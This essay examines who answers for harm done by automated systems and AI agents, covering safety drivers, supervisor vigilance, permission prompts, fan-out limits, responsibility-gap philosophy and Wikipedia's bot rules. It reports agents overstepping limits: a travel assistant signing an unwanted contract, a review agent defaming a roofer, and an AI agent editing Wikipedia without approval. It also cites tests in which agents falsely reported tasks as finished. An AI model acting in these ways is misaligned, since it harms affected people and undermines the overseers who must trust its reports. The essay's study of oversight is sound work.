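*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) may explain some of the disagreement. Its 628 participants read about humans and machines that each acted independently, in driving, medicine and war. They blamed whichever one had broken a rule, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine. Perhaps people blame a human more when her job was to supervise, because they feel she should have been paying attention. This would fit Awad's results and Vasquez's case but would not explain Liu's finding, which also concerned cars that a human had to supervise.

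People may blame someone who wasn't in control. According to *Not in Control, but Liable?*, people hold users of fully driverless cars responsible because they expect users to foresee harm, even though they don't believe the users have more control.

### When the operator deserves it

Not every blamed operator is a victim. Vasquez, McGee and Motin all had simple ways to avoid a crash and did not use them. If the law excused anyone who worked with an automated system, safety drivers would have less reason to put their phones away. Elish herself thinks it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because society cannot do the same with a machine. She objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and seldom the designer's.

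A named person can also help expose a company's failings. McGee settled with the victims and then testified that he had trusted Autopilot too much, which supported their case against Tesla. Forkner's defence drew attention to what Boeing's engineers had kept from him. An operator who faces prison has a strong motive to show what her employer did wrong, and her lawyers can demand the relevant documents.

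Prosecuting the named person can expose a company's failings only if the case gets far enough. Vasquez's plea bargain spared her a possible prison sentence, but it also meant there was no trial at which Uber's managers could be questioned. Most of what the public knows about Uber's failings comes from the NTSB, which would have investigated even if nobody had charged her. The benefit is real, but prosecuting the named person is a harsh way to get information.

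### What separates fair blame from scapegoating

The most important difference between these cases is what the operator could have known and done at the time. Motin had half an hour and a working radar. Vasquez had a few seconds, which would have been enough if she had been watching. The 737 MAX pilots on the first flight had to counteract software that nobody had told them about. Leite Neves da Luz's idea of a capability gap covers much the same problem at sea.

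It also matters why the operator lacked time or information. Vasquez was short of time partly because she was looking down, so the shortage doesn't fully excuse her. But people are bad at watching a machine that almost never fails, and the NTSB found that Uber had done too little about this known problem. A company that relies for safety on a task people do badly shares the blame, even if the operator was careless.

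An operator who deserves blame can still be made a scapegoat for the rest of the failure. Convicting Aziz Riad was fair, but it would have been unfair to conclude that he was the only reason two people died. The Florida jury avoided that mistake by considering the driver and the manufacturer together.

Who gets blamed also depends on the order in which facts emerge. Elish contrasts her main cases with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose faulty software gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians who operated it largely escaped blame. They could not see that the machine had failed, and investigators had spent months tracing the fault to the manufacturer before the accidents became widely known. In Tempe, by contrast, the police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that she might seek charges against the driver. Polk cleared Uber in March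 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings about the company.

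## Can one person supervise a fast agent, or thousands of them?

Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in Tempe, had one car to watch and a few seconds to react. An AI agent can sign a contract faster than that, and one person may run hundreds of agents at once. A supervisor's attention fades even with only one agent to watch. With enough agents, she doesn't have time to look at each one, however hard she concentrates.

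### Why watching is hard

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who was studying radar operators, asked people to watch a pointer tick round a blank dial and report the rare jumps that were twice as long as usual. The longer they watched, the more jumps they missed. *Underload on the Road*, a study of partly automated driving, reports that most of the decline in tasks like this comes in the first 15 minutes, and that a decline is more likely when the signals are rare and the task demands little. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites an experiment in which target detection fell by 15% within half an hour.

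Supervising an agent that is nearly always right is a job of this kind, although the effect varies in strength. In *Mind the road*, a driving simulator study, people's reactions to hazards did not slow significantly overall. They slowed slightly over time in a partly automated car and stayed about the same when people drove themselves.

Even an alert supervisor may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when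 the suggestion was correct and only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Correct suggestions presumably helped the radiologists, so the gap overstates the harm done by wrong ones. The AI product was also imaginary, so the figures don't transfer directly to a hospital. But even the experts misread more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. Choosing a senior person as the responsible human would therefore help, but it wouldn't be enough.

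Someone who spots a problem still needs time to understand it and take over. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) studied these delays with people who each supervised four simulated military drones. An operator who has lost track of the situation may take seconds to minutes to realise that a drone needs help. Even in a highly automated version, where the software acted unless the operator objected, this kind of delay cut the estimated number of drones one person could handle by 36%.

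A drone can often circle while it waits for instructions, but an online agent waits only if somebody built it to. The assistant in the Lisbon example could have joined the travel club before a supervisor had read the first line of the terms.

### How people answer permission prompts

One way to supervise a fast agent is to make it stop and ask for approval. By default, Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask its users to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

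In a more worrying experiment, the company paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

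Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated checker the default, so it had an interest in how they came out. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where they had less to lose than a programmer whose own files were at risk. But even if real users caught dangerous commands three times as often, they would still approve more than half of them.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts a task. Some of these rejections must be about taste rather than danger, but they show that people read the plans. A person's judgement seems more useful on a few large decisions than on hundreds of small ones.

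People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is the work the agent does between the user's instruction and its next stop. In effect, experienced users stop checking each action and intervene when something looks wrong.

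The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

Anthropic concludes that laws should not require a human to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company would benefit from the absence of such a law, but its later experiment with the testers supports the conclusion. The data on interruptions is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show whether users interrupted at the right moments. Programmers can also run code to see if it works before they release it, which isn't possible with a two-year contract.

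### The fan-out formula

Roboticists have a formula for fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) set out an early version. It uses neglect time, which is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time, which is how much attention it then needs.

Fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

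Suppose an AI agent can work alone for 10 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of a supervisor's attention. During those 10 minutes, the supervisor can attend to 20 other agents for 30 seconds each, so she can supervise 21 in total.

If she has 1,000 agents, she must check the other 999 in the same 10 minutes, which leaves about 0.6 seconds for each, too little time to read a sentence. To give every agent its 30 seconds, she would need agents that could safely work alone for more than eight hours. The formula therefore doesn't rule out one supervisor for 1,000 agents, but it requires agents reliable enough to be left alone that long.

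Even 21 is optimistic, because the formula holds only under generous assumptions. The agents must be alike and work independently, and no two may need help at the same moment. The supervisor must notice every problem immediately, switch between agents without losing track of what she was doing, and never take a break. The attention each agent needs must also stay the same as more are added, although Olsen and Goodrich themselves expected the effort per robot to rise, since the operator has more to remember.

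Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the supervisor should have 14 agents, not 21. Cummings and Mitchell also correct the formula by adding the time a machine waits for help to the interaction time. If agents wait 30 seconds on average, the formula gives 11 agents instead of 21. In their drone simulation, waiting cut the predicted number by up to 67%. A cut that large would leave the supervisor with about seven agents. Cummings and Mitchell call even the corrected figure an upper limit.

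*Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a simulated search task in which adding robots beyond about eight brought little further benefit. Earlier research cited in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) put the number at eight to twelve. These figures depend heavily on the task, so they are not a natural limit for AI agents.

An average workload can also hide dangerous moments when several agents need attention at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robots, estimates that ten robots would take up between 8.5% and 30.8% of one operator's time, depending on the task. The paper cautions that these averages don't cap the number of simultaneous alerts or the waiting times. The master in Bergen was supervising only three ships, but all of them needed her within two minutes.

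Many AI agents run on the same model, so they may be especially likely to need help at the same time. If an airline redesigns its booking page, every travel assistant that uses the page could get stuck in the same minute.

### Forty-three taxis, 88 bots

Some companies already have far more machines than staff to help them. The driverless taxi company Waymo told the US Senate in a February 2026 letter that it had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time and more than 3,000 vehicles (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). That is roughly 43 vehicles for each person, although some of those vehicles are parked or charging. Trip numbers give a better idea of the workload. Waymo provides 400,000 paid trips a week, or about 34 an hour for each staff member on duty.

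These people do not supervise 43 taxis the way Vasquez was supposed to supervise one, because they don't watch the vehicles. When a taxi encounters a situation its software can't interpret confidently, it sends a request, and whoever is free and qualified answers, usually within seconds. The taxi keeps driving itself in the meantime and may reject the advice. According to Markey's office's copy of the letter, the vast majority of requests are resolved before anyone answers.

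Waymo's ratio shows that one person can advise many machines if the machines request help when they need it and can operate safely while they wait. But nothing prompts a taxi to request help when it is wrong without registering any uncertainty. The person can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office from the same investigation, describes a Waymo taxi that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information.

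Outsiders cannot tell how busy these staff are. Waymo treats its official ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, and all seven companies that the senator questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff help. A regulator would need this information to judge whether a named supervisor had too many vehicles.

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents are supposed to write the posts. In early 2026 the security company Wiz found a misconfigured database that exposed the site's records. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the records listed 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents per owner.

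That is four times as many agents per person as in the example above, but it is poor evidence that anyone was supervising 88 working agents. Anyone could register millions of agents with a simple program, and the site could not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. The records do show how easily one person can be listed as the owner of many agents. Moltbook had an owner on file for each agent, but this did not show whether the owner had read any posts.

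### Can a rule about oversight make things worse?

The legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green argued in 2022 that requiring a person to check an algorithm can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green examined 41 policies that require such checks, for example when an official uses a computer's risk score to make a decision. The policies assume that people can catch the algorithm's mistakes, but research suggests that they mostly can't. Green argued that the requirement then makes a flawed system seem safe enough to use and shifts blame from the agency and the software's seller to the official who was supposed to check it.

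Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public has a say. The argument is about government decisions, but it easily applies to online agents too. A company that must name a human for each agent could put one employee's name on 1,000 forms and consider the safety problem solved.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept much of this criticism. They agree that appointing overseers can create an illusion of control, a risk for laws such as the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. They propose dividing oversight among several roles instead of relying on one person watching a screen. Some people correct individual outputs as they appear, others look for patterns over days or weeks and redesign the system, and compliance staff enforce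 the rules. For systems made of many interacting agents, they suggest that watching in real time may be infeasible and that companies may need to build in limits before launch.

### Limits, alerts and audits

A limit takes about as much effort to set for 1,000 agents as for one. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* describes a similar benefit for robot operators, who can increase fan-out by sending a single command to a whole group. But somebody has to think of the right limit. The Lisbon assistant's fare and first month's membership came to only £350, so a £400 spending cap would not have stopped it, but a ban on signing any contract longer than a month would have.

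Alerts bring in a human for cases the limits don't settle, but they work only if there are few of them. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents took were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. At that rate, if 1,000 agents each took 100 actions in a day and asked one person about only the irreversible ones, she would get 800 requests. Answering them would take six hours and forty minutes at 30 seconds each. She could just about answer them all, but she would pass 50 requests within the first half hour, and Anthropic's testers caught only one dangerous command in twenty after 50 requests.

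Audits handle large numbers best. If one contract in a hundred is bad, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one bad contract, whether the agents signed ten thousand contracts or ten million. An audit comes too late for the customers in the sample, but the auditor can take her time, and her findings can protect everyone who books afterwards. A weekly audit would also be much quicker than the 70 days it took to discover the median incident in Vogel's figures.

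These methods answer Green's criticism only if a company checks that they work. It could run a test like Anthropic's, slipping a few bad contracts into the supervisor's queue and counting how many she stops. If she stops only one in seven, the company should not describe her as a safeguard.

### What a named human could still do

The travel company's contractor had a shift supervisor watching 400 assistants. No one could read every contract before an assistant signed it, or catch the one bad contract as it went through. A named person could still decide what the assistants may do without asking, how many of them run at once and how many colleagues answer their alerts. That person could also read the audits, have the software changed, explain an incident to the regulator and make sure customers got their money back.

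This role is closer to an airline's accountable manager than to a pilot in command or a drone flight coordinator. The contractor's shift supervisor has no power over budgets or rules, so the travel company would need to name one of its own executives.

The shift supervisor could keep the stop button, since halting 400 assistants takes no longer than halting one. But stopping them all would also interrupt hundreds of customers whose bookings had no problems. She would need to know in advance which kinds of problems justified a full stop, and that her employer would not punish her for a false alarm.

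## Does naming a person make that person responsible?

A company can name a responsible human for an agent only after someone takes on the role, usually by signing something. Philosophers disagree about what signing changes.

In a hypothetical case, a property company uses an AI agent to find tradespeople and post reviews of them online. The company wants a responsible human for every agent, so a manager hands one of its engineers a form that reads "I accept responsibility for everything this agent does", and she signs it. Three months later, the agent posts a warning that a local roofer has been convicted of fraud. He has no convictions and has never worked for the company. He loses two contracts before anyone takes the post down.

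How we judge the engineer seems to depend on what she did before the launch. She might have tested the agent for weeks without ever seeing it mention a criminal record, or she might have noticed that it mixed up people with the same name and launched it anyway. She would have signed the same form in either case.

### The responsibility gap

Nobody at the company decided to accuse the roofer. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines would produce more and more cases like this, in which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

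The argument starts from the premise that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes this control to the user by explaining what the machine will do. If someone burns down his house with a normal candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

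A manufacturer can't explain in a manual what a machine will do if it keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. A machine that learns by trial and error is also bound to make errors. With software agents, the maker often can't observe what they do, and so may not learn of a mistake until much later. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

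Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reaches the stricter conclusion that using autonomous weapons in war would be unethical. He argues that a just war requires somebody whom we can justly hold responsible for the deaths, and that nobody meets this requirement when such a weapon kills. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and they couldn't predict its choices once it had learned from experience. The commanding officer sent it into battle, but the orders did not determine what it did. The aircraft can't suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but too immature to bear the blame themselves.

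Both arguments depend on what counts as control. The careful engineer had no control over the post about the roofer, but she may have had some control over whether the agent could publish accusations unchecked. Matthias gives little weight to this kind of control. He says that knowing 97% of lifts run almost perfectly doesn't help settle who is responsible, because it doesn't guarantee against errors. He seems to dismiss this knowledge too quickly. Someone who knows that an agent gets three reviews in a hundred wrong, and lets it publish them all, is risking other people's reputations, and we can ask whether that risk was reasonable.

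Sparrow's argument fits the roofer's case less well, because the argument is about machines that could choose their own targets and perhaps their own ends. The review agent was pursuing a goal the company had given it. Sparrow allows that an officer may still be responsible for firing a weapon that is merely unpredictable, such as a shell that may land off target.

### Signing a blank check

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, agree with Sparrow that neither the programmer nor the machine can take the blame, but they think a volunteer could. A president or general could accept blame in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do, even if this agreement were her only connection to the weapons' actions. They call this "blank check" responsibility.

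Champagne and Tonkens propose that a general accept blame for what the weapons do as a condition of holding the office, in exchange for its prestige. She would also get the praise if the weapons behaved well. They compare her to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for the officers under her as part of the job. A general who expected to be punished would have good reason to test the weapons first. The weapons should not be deployed unless someone is willing to accept the blame for them.

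One proposal is for a human volunteer to take the blame for harm an AI agent causes. Its proponents admit that this resembles scapegoating, since in both cases people blame someone who may not have caused the harm, but they argue that the volunteer, unlike a scapegoat, has given informed consent.

By that standard, the engineer's signature does little to make her responsible. She holds no high office, she may not have understood the risks, and she might have lost her job if she had refused her manager. Champagne and Tonkens say that if someone is forced to sign, the responsibility arguably belongs to whoever forced them.

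Their proposal looks better if the company's chief executive signs instead, fully informed and under no pressure. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard made a similar proposal for weapons in 2022. According to *A Moral Bind?* (2023), a reply to their proposal, they would allow autonomous weapons only if some human accepts responsibility beforehand for actions that nobody could have predicted or intended.

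### What a promise can and can't create

But blame implies a fault. The careless engineer knew about the mix-ups and launched the agent anyway, so she deserves blame whether or not she signed the blank check. The careful engineer did nothing wrong, and signing doesn't change that. The chief executive, too, deserves blame only if she was at fault, however freely she signs.

The law sometimes convicts people without proof of fault, and defenders of the blank check could point to this in reply. But those offences are mostly minor and carry little stigma, whereas a conviction for a war crime publicly marks someone as having done something terrible.

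A promise can create a duty to pay or a duty to explain. If the engineer had promised to cover any losses the agent caused, she would owe the roofer money, as a guarantor owes a bank when a borrower defaults.

It can even lead to fault indirectly. If the engineer had promised to read the agent's posts every morning and stopped after a week, she would be to blame for leaving the accusation online, because she broke her promise. For much the same reason, ships' captains are a poor precedent for a form that makes her responsible for "everything". The master of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* lost his certificate for his own failing, not just that of the assistant bosun who was asleep. The engineer's form gives her no particular task, so nobody can tell whether she has kept her promise.

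### Volunteering to answer

Kiener (2025) defends a more modest kind of volunteering. He treats taking responsibility as a "normative power", an ability to change what people owe each other by saying so, as patients do when they consent to an operation. In his account, a person can make herself answerable for harm that an AI system causes, but not blameworthy for it. She then owes the victim an explanation and perhaps an apology, and should try to prevent it from happening again. Kiener first gave this account in 2022, along with the objection above to the blank check.

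A person can take responsibility for harm caused by an AI system either before or after it happens. But she must have been involved in developing or using the system, because a stranger who claimed responsibility might insult the victim or distract attention from the people who ought to answer for it.

Kiener's main argument is an analogy with promises. On one theory, promises bind us because people have an interest in controlling what others owe them. Someone who suffers harm has a similar interest in being owed an explanation and in deciding whether to let the other person off. If nobody owes the roofer anything, he is in much the same position as someone whose van was damaged by hail.

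An obvious weakness is that the engineer can decline. Kiener concedes that volunteers may not close the gap completely, but thinks a person can have a duty to come forward when the harm is severe and nobody else can meaningfully do so. Employers could also make answerability a condition of certain jobs. That would be fairer than making blame a condition, because an innocent employee would have to explain herself but not accept guilt.

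She may also have no idea why the agent connected the roofer with fraud. She can still tell him how she tested it, which web pages it had read and who let it publish without a check. Those facts would probably help him more than a technical account of the model. But she can offer him little more than sympathy if her employer won't let her see the records or talk about the decision.

### Was the engineer in control?

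Campaigners had been calling for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons for several years before the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out a theory of it in 2018. The theory doesn't require anyone to steer a system from moment to moment. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) restates its two conditions, tracking and tracing.

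A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour follows the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would act differently if those reasons were different. The property company has a reason not to publish accusations it hasn't checked. The agent was not tracking that reason if it would have posted the same accusation whether the company welcomed or banned rumours.

A system can track narrow reasons but not broader ones. A self-driving car might brake for every pedestrian but not follow its owner's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, the agent might keep every review under 200 words, as instructed, without responding at all to the company's wish to treat strangers fairly.

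The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or operates the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it. The careless engineer meets this condition because she knew about the mix-ups and could have delayed the launch. The careful engineer probably meets it too, because she spent weeks testing the agent. But an engineer who had never used the agent, and signed because her manager needed a name that afternoon, would not meet it.

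Meaningful control requires both conditions. Even with a careful engineer in charge, the company may have lacked meaningful control over an agent that ignored the company's reasons. The signature doesn't make the agent more responsive to anyone's reasons or improve the engineer's understanding of how the agent works.

### Perhaps there is no gap

Some writers deny that AI itself creates an accountability gap. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) attributes any such gap to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". The roofer's case largely supports this view. Somebody at the company let the agent publish without a check, and anyone who works with language models should know that they sometimes make false statements about real people.

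In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that the problem is too much responsibility, not too little. The engineer, her manager and the model's developer might all owe the roofer an answer. As Baum and colleagues explain, one person's responsibility doesn't shrink because somebody else is responsible too. This is a good reply to a company that wants to name only the engineer.

Oimann (2023) reviews the debate about autonomous weapons and sorts philosophers by whether they think responsibility gaps exist, are a new moral problem and can be solved. A gap in blame can exist if everyone took reasonable care and the agent still did something no one could have foreseen. But such cases are not entirely new. Matthias himself mentions a technician who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, and says that in such accidents nobody is responsible and society bears the cost.

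The roofer could fairly object that he, not society, bears the loss from this accident, while the company profits from the agent. That is a strong argument for making the company pay him, but it doesn't show that any individual is guilty.

### The search for someone to punish

People who have suffered harm often want punishment as well as money. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* lists the philosopher John Danaher among writers who have discussed the worry that nobody would be a suitable target for punishment. Danaher called this problem the "retribution gap" in 2016. He argued that people look for someone to punish when an agent causes serious harm, so as robots cause more of it, people will want to punish the robots or those who made and used them. But the robots can't deserve punishment, and the humans often won't. One danger he saw was scapegoating.

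The evidence for this prediction is mixed. Experiments have had conflicting results on whether people blame a human more than the machine she supervises. Prosecutors in Arizona did charge only the safety driver after the Tempe crash, but she was partly at fault, so the case is not a pure example of a retribution gap.

If Danaher is right, designating a responsible human could make scapegoating easier. A journalist or angry reader who wanted to know who had defamed the roofer would find the engineer's name on the form and could easily blame her, even if she had been careful. They might never learn who decided that the agent could publish without review.

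### Six options or one

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how responsible supervisors feel when software narrows their choices. Their 274 participants each watched ten videos of a simulated delivery drone. When the drone got into trouble, for example in bad weather, a sound signalled the participant to take over. Ten seconds later, six possible actions appeared, and they had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

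One group could choose any of the six actions. For the other groups, a simulated AI system greyed out actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the last round every action led to a crash, so all participants experienced at least one crash. They then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

Participants with a single option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. The groups with two and six options did not differ significantly. The single-option group also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had understood less about it. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between groups. The paper is inconsistent about whether ratings of the AI system's responsibility did.

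The single-option group also chose faster and more accurately. Cutting the options from six to four or two did not measurably improve accuracy, so in this experiment the software made the drone safer only when it gave the human no real choice.

The last round suggests that feeling responsible is a poor guide to being responsible. No choice could have saved the drone, yet participants with six options felt more responsible than those with one. Some may have been thinking of their mistakes in earlier rounds, when the right choice would have prevented a crash. Most participants were also novices, and nothing real was at stake.

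Still, the result suggests a way to make a powerless supervisor feel guilty. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer "pseudo-choices", which look like decisions but give the person no real influence. If the property company gave its engineer an "approve" and a "reject" button for each review, but no information about the roofer, she might well feel responsible for the post but would be no better able to tell that it was false.

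### Setting the rules in advance

Since nobody can check every action of a fast agent without making it pointless, Baum and colleagues want people to do more of the work before and after it acts. They call this "anticipatory oversight". The person in charge first writes a "normative agenda", which sets out the conditions under which the agent may act. For the review agent, it might contain:

- a purpose, such as helping the company and other landlords find reliable tradespeople
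- a boundary, such as reviewing only businesses that the company has hired
- a consideration to weigh in unclear cases, such as putting a stranger's reputation ahead of quick publication
- a trigger for calling in a human, such as any claim that someone has committed a crime.

Either the boundary or the trigger would have stopped the post about the roofer, if the agent had obeyed it. After the agent has acted, the person in charge reviews what it did and revises the agenda. The review can reveal problems that no single action would show. In the paper's example, an agent handling a research leader's correspondence has a good reason each time it declines a meeting, but over a week it disproportionately turns down students who need supervision.

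The person in charge is answerable for harms that her role required her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong. The paper calls this "strict moral answerability". The philosopher David Shoemaker has objected that nobody can be answerable for a harm she had no chance to respond to at the time. Baum and colleagues reply that she had that chance earlier, when she could have taken precautions. She is open to blame only if she can neither justify what she did nor offer an excuse.

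This is close to the earlier view of Kiener, who is a co-author, but the careful engineer no longer has to volunteer. She would owe the roofer an explanation because of her role, even if she had never signed the form.

The scheme also helps separate her failures from other people's. If she forgot to include a rule about criminal accusations, or never read the agent's posts, the failure may be hers. If she wrote a clear rule and the agent ignored it, the agent's provider has to answer for that. The paper leaves open who should compensate the roofer.

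Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an agenda can become paperwork that gives an illusion of control. They also doubt that today's agents meet the technical conditions, citing tests in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. They argue that companies should postpone using high-risk agents that can't meet those conditions.

Their account covers one person in charge of one or more agents, but not yet cases where several people share the oversight or an institution is in charge. The engineer may be in one of those cases, since her manager can overrule her. If she asked for a human check on accusations and he refused, she can tell the roofer that, but the manager should explain why there was no check.

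## Has software that acts on its own ever had a named human behind it?

People were running programs that acted without approval for each step long before anyone asked an engineer to take responsibility for an AI agent, and someone had to decide who would answer for those programs. Web crawlers, which fetch pages for search engines, have had a convention for this since the 1990s. Wikipedia has required a human operator for each of its editing bots since 2002. More recently, financial regulators have required firms to record who or what is behind each trade. These arrangements differ in whom they name, whether anyone checks the name, what that person can do and what happens when the software fails.

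### A return address for robots

When a browser or crawler requests a page from a website, it sends a few lines of information called headers. One of these, the "From" header, holds an email address. Connected's *10.8 From* reproduces the rule for this header from the 1996 version of HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages. The address should belong to the human who controls the software, and that person "accepts responsibility for the method performed". A method is a type of request, such as fetching a page or submitting a form. Robots in particular were supposed to include the header, so that a site's staff could reach someone if a robot caused trouble.

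This single line of text meets the middle version of the demand for a responsible human, which requires a name but doesn't guarantee control. Early etiquette for robot owners gave the same advice. O'Reilly's *Robot Etiquette* recommends putting a contact address in the From header and warns owners to expect questions and complaints.

The current standard, *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding et al., 2022), keeps the From header as a way to contact someone but drops the wording about that person accepting responsibility. Robots should still send a valid address, while browsers should leave the header out unless the user chooses otherwise, to protect privacy.

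Nobody checks the address, so a crawler's owner can enter a stranger's. Both versions of the standard warn sites not to use the address to decide whom to let in. If the owner ignores a complaint, the site can block the crawler, but it doesn't need the address to do that.

No one seems to have published a count of how many robots send the From header, and the evidence is patchy. http.dev, a reference site for web developers, describes it as crawler etiquette that is "largely retired". Some people still use it. In *Send a From Header When You Crawl*, Hearth describes requiring it in software for several projects. A 2008 Google blog post showed the company's own crawler sending the header. The address was the crawler's, not a named person's, and Google had written "(at)" instead of "@", although the standard asks for a machine-usable address.

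O'Reilly's *Robotic HTTP* observes that most robots have identified themselves through the User-Agent header instead of From. User-Agent names the software, though some robot owners add contact details. Site owners also use it to decide what to block. *You appear to be an AI crawler or using an AI agent* (Siebenmann, 2026) explains a policy of blocking all AI agents, "whether or not there is a human being behind them", and invites people to get in touch if the system has misidentified their software. Under that policy, a name in the From header would not help an agent's owner.

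Suppose the property company's review agent had sent the engineer's email address in a header with every request. If the review site's staff had noticed the false post and looked in their logs, they could have emailed her about it. The roofer would have been no better off, because visitors to the site never see the header.

### A driving licence for bots

A Wikipedia bot is a program that edits pages without a person deciding on each edit. The English-language Wikipedia's bot policy requires an operator to get approval before running one. The operator posts a request stating precisely what the bot will do, and other editors comment. The Bot Approvals Group, a panel of experienced volunteers, usually allows a short trial first. Approval covers only the task in the request, so a bot approved to archive old discussions can't start sorting articles into categories. One editor compares approval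 to a driving licence, because people who drive without one can get into trouble even if they drive well, and having one doesn't entitle them to hurt anyone.

Each bot needs its own account, and the account's page must prominently show who operates it. The operator is responsible for the bot's edits and must repair any damage. She must also answer questions and complaints about the bot herself, and shouldn't use the bot's account to do so.

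Wikipedia normally identifies a bot's operator by username, since it lets people edit under pseudonyms and forbids editors to expose one another's real identities. A username doesn't help much if someone wants to sue the operator. But the vetting is more demanding than a quick identity check. An operator should be an editor in good standing with experience of the kind of work the bot will do, and other editors can look through everything the operator has done on the site.

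Many Wikipedia bots have a stop button on their page for other editors to use, and any administrator can block a bot that breaks the terms of its approval. The operator stays responsible even if she lets other people control the bot. This arrangement is better than the travel company's, where one shift supervisor had the only stop button for 400 assistants, because the people who notice the damage can stop the bot themselves.

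The policy also limits speed. Bots should run slowly enough for people to review their edits when necessary, and by convention they make no more than 20 edits a minute without explicit approval. A bot that ran at that rate all day would still make 28,800 edits, which nobody would read in full, but the limit reduces the damage a bot can do before somebody notices.

Unsupervised bots generally may not make changes that depend on context. They may not even correct spelling, because an operator can't foresee every case where an apparent mistake is deliberate, as in a quotation. An AI agent would have trouble meeting these terms, because people often use one when they don't want to specify its method, and almost everything it writes depends on context.

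### The agent called Tom

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist started editing Wikipedia without approval. According to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, its articles included ones on two AI safety topics, Constitutional AI and scalable oversight. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* gives the fullest account of what happened next.

Volunteers who check new articles recognised that a machine had written the text. When they raised this on 6 March, the account confirmed that it was an AI agent, built with Anthropic's model Claude and OpenClaw, a program that lets a model act on its own. The agent, which called itself Tom, added a notice to its user page that included the words "I take responsibility". Under the bot policy, a human operator should have made that statement.

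One editor posted a string of characters designed to make Claude stop responding, and the agent stopped replying. Another editor blocked the account. Gizmodo reports that the block was over unapproved bot scripts, and that a post on the agent's blog acknowledged that the ban was consistent with Wikipedia's policies.

A few days later, the editor who had blocked the account asked what it had been for. The agent's reply included the full name of its supposed operator. The editors wanted a human to answer for the account, but they couldn't tell whether the name was correct, and their rules protect people from exposure. If the name was false, angry editors could have gone after someone who had nothing to do with the account.

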